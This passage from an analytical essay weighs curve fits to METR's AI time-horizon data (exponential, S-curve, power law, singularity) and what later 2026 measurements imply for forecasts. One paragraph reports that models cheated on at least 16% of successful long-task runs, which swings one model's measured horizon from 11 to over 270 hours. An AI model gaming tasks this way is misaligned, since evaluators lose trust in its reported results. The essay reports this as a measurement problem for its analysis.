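Such a horizon is also extremely sensitive near that date. A follow-up post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, applies the definition to Opus 4.5 and gets the figure in its title, which is about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon would be 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date of human-level performance would move only from early to late 2026.

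### A parameter that the data hardly constrain

The sum that gave 10T does not include the starting horizon. If the current doubling takes 131 days, the singularity arrives after 1,310 days, whether the AI's horizon today is five hours or five seconds. The blogger titotal criticised the *AI 2027* timelines model on these grounds in 2025, arguing that its faster-than-exponential curve largely fixed the date in advance and had little empirical support.

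The date of the singularity depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. If each takes 10% less time, the singularity comes after 3.6 years. With a 5% reduction it comes after 7.2 years, and with 2%, after 17.9 years. The second doubling would take 118 days under a 10% reduction and 128 days under a 2% reduction. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158, which is far too wide to detect a ten-day difference.

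Kwa makes the same point about the model the *AI 2027* team has used since. The model's "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one. Changing this parameter can move the forecast for the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and he says there is little data on it.

Growth has fallen short of the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027*, though a slower curve of the same type could still be right. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that the *AI 2027* line reached four hours by the end of that year. The best measured value by then was 66 minutes, for GPT-5.2, with an interval from 32 to 132 minutes. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still below four hours, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

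METR also reports that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, another curve with a finite-time singularity. That counts against a singularity in the near future, but a hyperbola whose singularity is far off looks almost exponential over a few years.

### Two S-curves and the horizons measured since

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* makes the opposite case, using the 15 models that had set a record on METR's original suite. It first fits a single S-curve to the horizon h as a function of the release date d:

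h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ's set the steepness and the timing. The fitted inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

The paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair. It scores both curves on raw minutes, a measure dominated by the last few models. The S-curve was fitted to raw minutes, while METR's line was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on models outside the fit.

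The paper's main model multiplies two S-curves together:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The first component, b, represents the base model. The second, r, represents reasoning and is zero for models without it. Their inflection points are 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. The mean squared error is 204, compared with 2,875 when both components are exponential. This forecast stays close to METR's line until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

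Multiplying S-curves can produce growth that looks exponential, because a new technology takes over as an old one flattens. The paper proves that the product of k equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows at k times the rate of a single curve well before the first inflection. After j inflections, only k − j curves are still growing, so the product grows at k − j times the single-curve rate. With a fixed number of equally steep curves, growth therefore slows step by step, and steady exponential growth requires new curves to keep being added. METR's doubling times have become shorter instead, which the model can explain only if the reasoning component was unusually steep.

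The horizons published since then provide a test. The values below are METR's corrected estimates on its enlarged suite, as listed by Metavert.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon in hours | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 |
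| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 |

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models released just before and after the June 2025 inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the original suite, so the single S-curve has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Opus 4.5 had scored 289 minutes on that suite before the paper appeared, although with a very wide interval. Even the lower ends of the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are above 3.4 hours, so the single S-curve has failed.

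The two-component forecast needs a rougher calculation. The last model in its data, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025. At METR's original pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach about six hours by July 2026. Both components are past their halfway points by then, so neither can double again, and the horizon must level off below four times that length, or about 24 hours. The Mythos Preview estimate is within that limit, but it came three months before the curve reaches even six hours.

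The paper presents its model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. One part of its argument still holds after these results, which is that extending METR's line assumes something will replace each source of progress as it runs out. A later inflection point would also fit the new data. METR declines to fit a logistic curve because the early part of one looks like an exponential and small changes in the data can move its ceiling enormously.

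### What one joint model can separate

METR first estimates a horizon for each model and then fits a line through the estimates. Moss (2026) fitted both stages at once in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In his model, each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random part, and the AIs' ability follows one of four shapes over time. If ability follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, and if it follows a quadratic, the horizon grows faster than that. A power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and an S-curve puts a ceiling on ability.

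All four shapes predicted left-out results about equally well. The table gives the mean date at which each shape reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals. The second horizon, 125 years, is an automated-coder threshold associated with the *AI 2027* team's model.

| Shape of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
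| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

These months appear to be calendar months of about 730 hours, because with his doubling time of 4.3 months the trend would reach METR's 167-hour working month about a year earlier. The three rising curves give dates that span ten months for the first threshold and two and a half years for the second.

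Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, but the data barely changed his initial range of plausible singularity dates. The data were more informative about the power law, where they favoured growth at least as fast as exponential. This doesn't rule out a plateau, because a power law can slow down but has no upper limit.

Moss acknowledges that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human task times as exact. A METR employee objected that the data go back to 2019 and that some of the shapes would fit the early models badly. Moss added the older models and again found little difference in fit. But the longer series has a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well. Epoch AI's tests of earlier and later data had likewise favoured separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. A forecaster therefore has to consider a fifth shape, in which growth is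 exponential before and after a break.

### The ceiling of the task suite

Data from more models should help to show whether the trend is exponential, faster or levelling off, but by early 2026 the best models were near the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. To estimate a model's time horizon, evaluators need tasks that it fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence to set an upper limit on its estimate, and concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and this applies to Mythos Preview, which has the highest horizon in the series.

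Even that measurement hardly helps to choose a data window. Mythos Preview came out four and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a corrected estimate of 4.9 hours. Projecting from that estimate with the three doubling times gives about 8, 10 and 14 hours for Mythos Preview. Its interval of 8.5 to 55.1 hours narrowly excludes the first projection and includes the other two, even without allowing for the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate.

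Errors in measuring the longest tasks can also make the trend appear to change shape, because they affect new models more than old ones. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, while those of older models changed less.

Cheating is a larger problem. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in June 2026, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The 11-hour figure is below the Mythos Preview estimate and would suggest that the trend is levelling off, while the 270-hour figure would suggest a sharp acceleration. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

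### Longer tasks and later evidence

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week. It gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months (about 110 days), equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

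Astra came out in September 2026, a little over nine months after Opus 4.5. Extrapolating from the three windows gives horizons of about 15, 24 and 49 hours for that date. Astra's reported horizon of a working week, or 40 hours, is closest to the 49-hour estimate, which comes from the fastest trend and uses data since 2024. The comparison is approximate because the reported figure is second-hand and rounded, and the tasks have changed. The previous change of task suite raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%.

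These results are strong evidence against a plateau in mid-2026. They are weaker evidence for a singularity, because a doubling time of 110 days is no shorter than the 88.6 days METR reported in January. Steady exponential growth after the break around 2024 fits the results best so far, although a doubling time that shortens by a few per cent at each step would look the same.

Two other measurements from late 2026 point in opposite directions. In one, METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the benchmark index it used measures easily checked tasks. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

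By contrast, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. The length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. Four months is a short period, and employees choose which work to give an AI, so the mix of tasks may have become harder as the models improved. Still, forecasts of automation are about tasks like these, and METR's suite contains few of them.

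METR's new suite includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One round of tests measures ability at a single point, so it can't show whether ability on such tasks is rising exponentially, faster or hardly at all.
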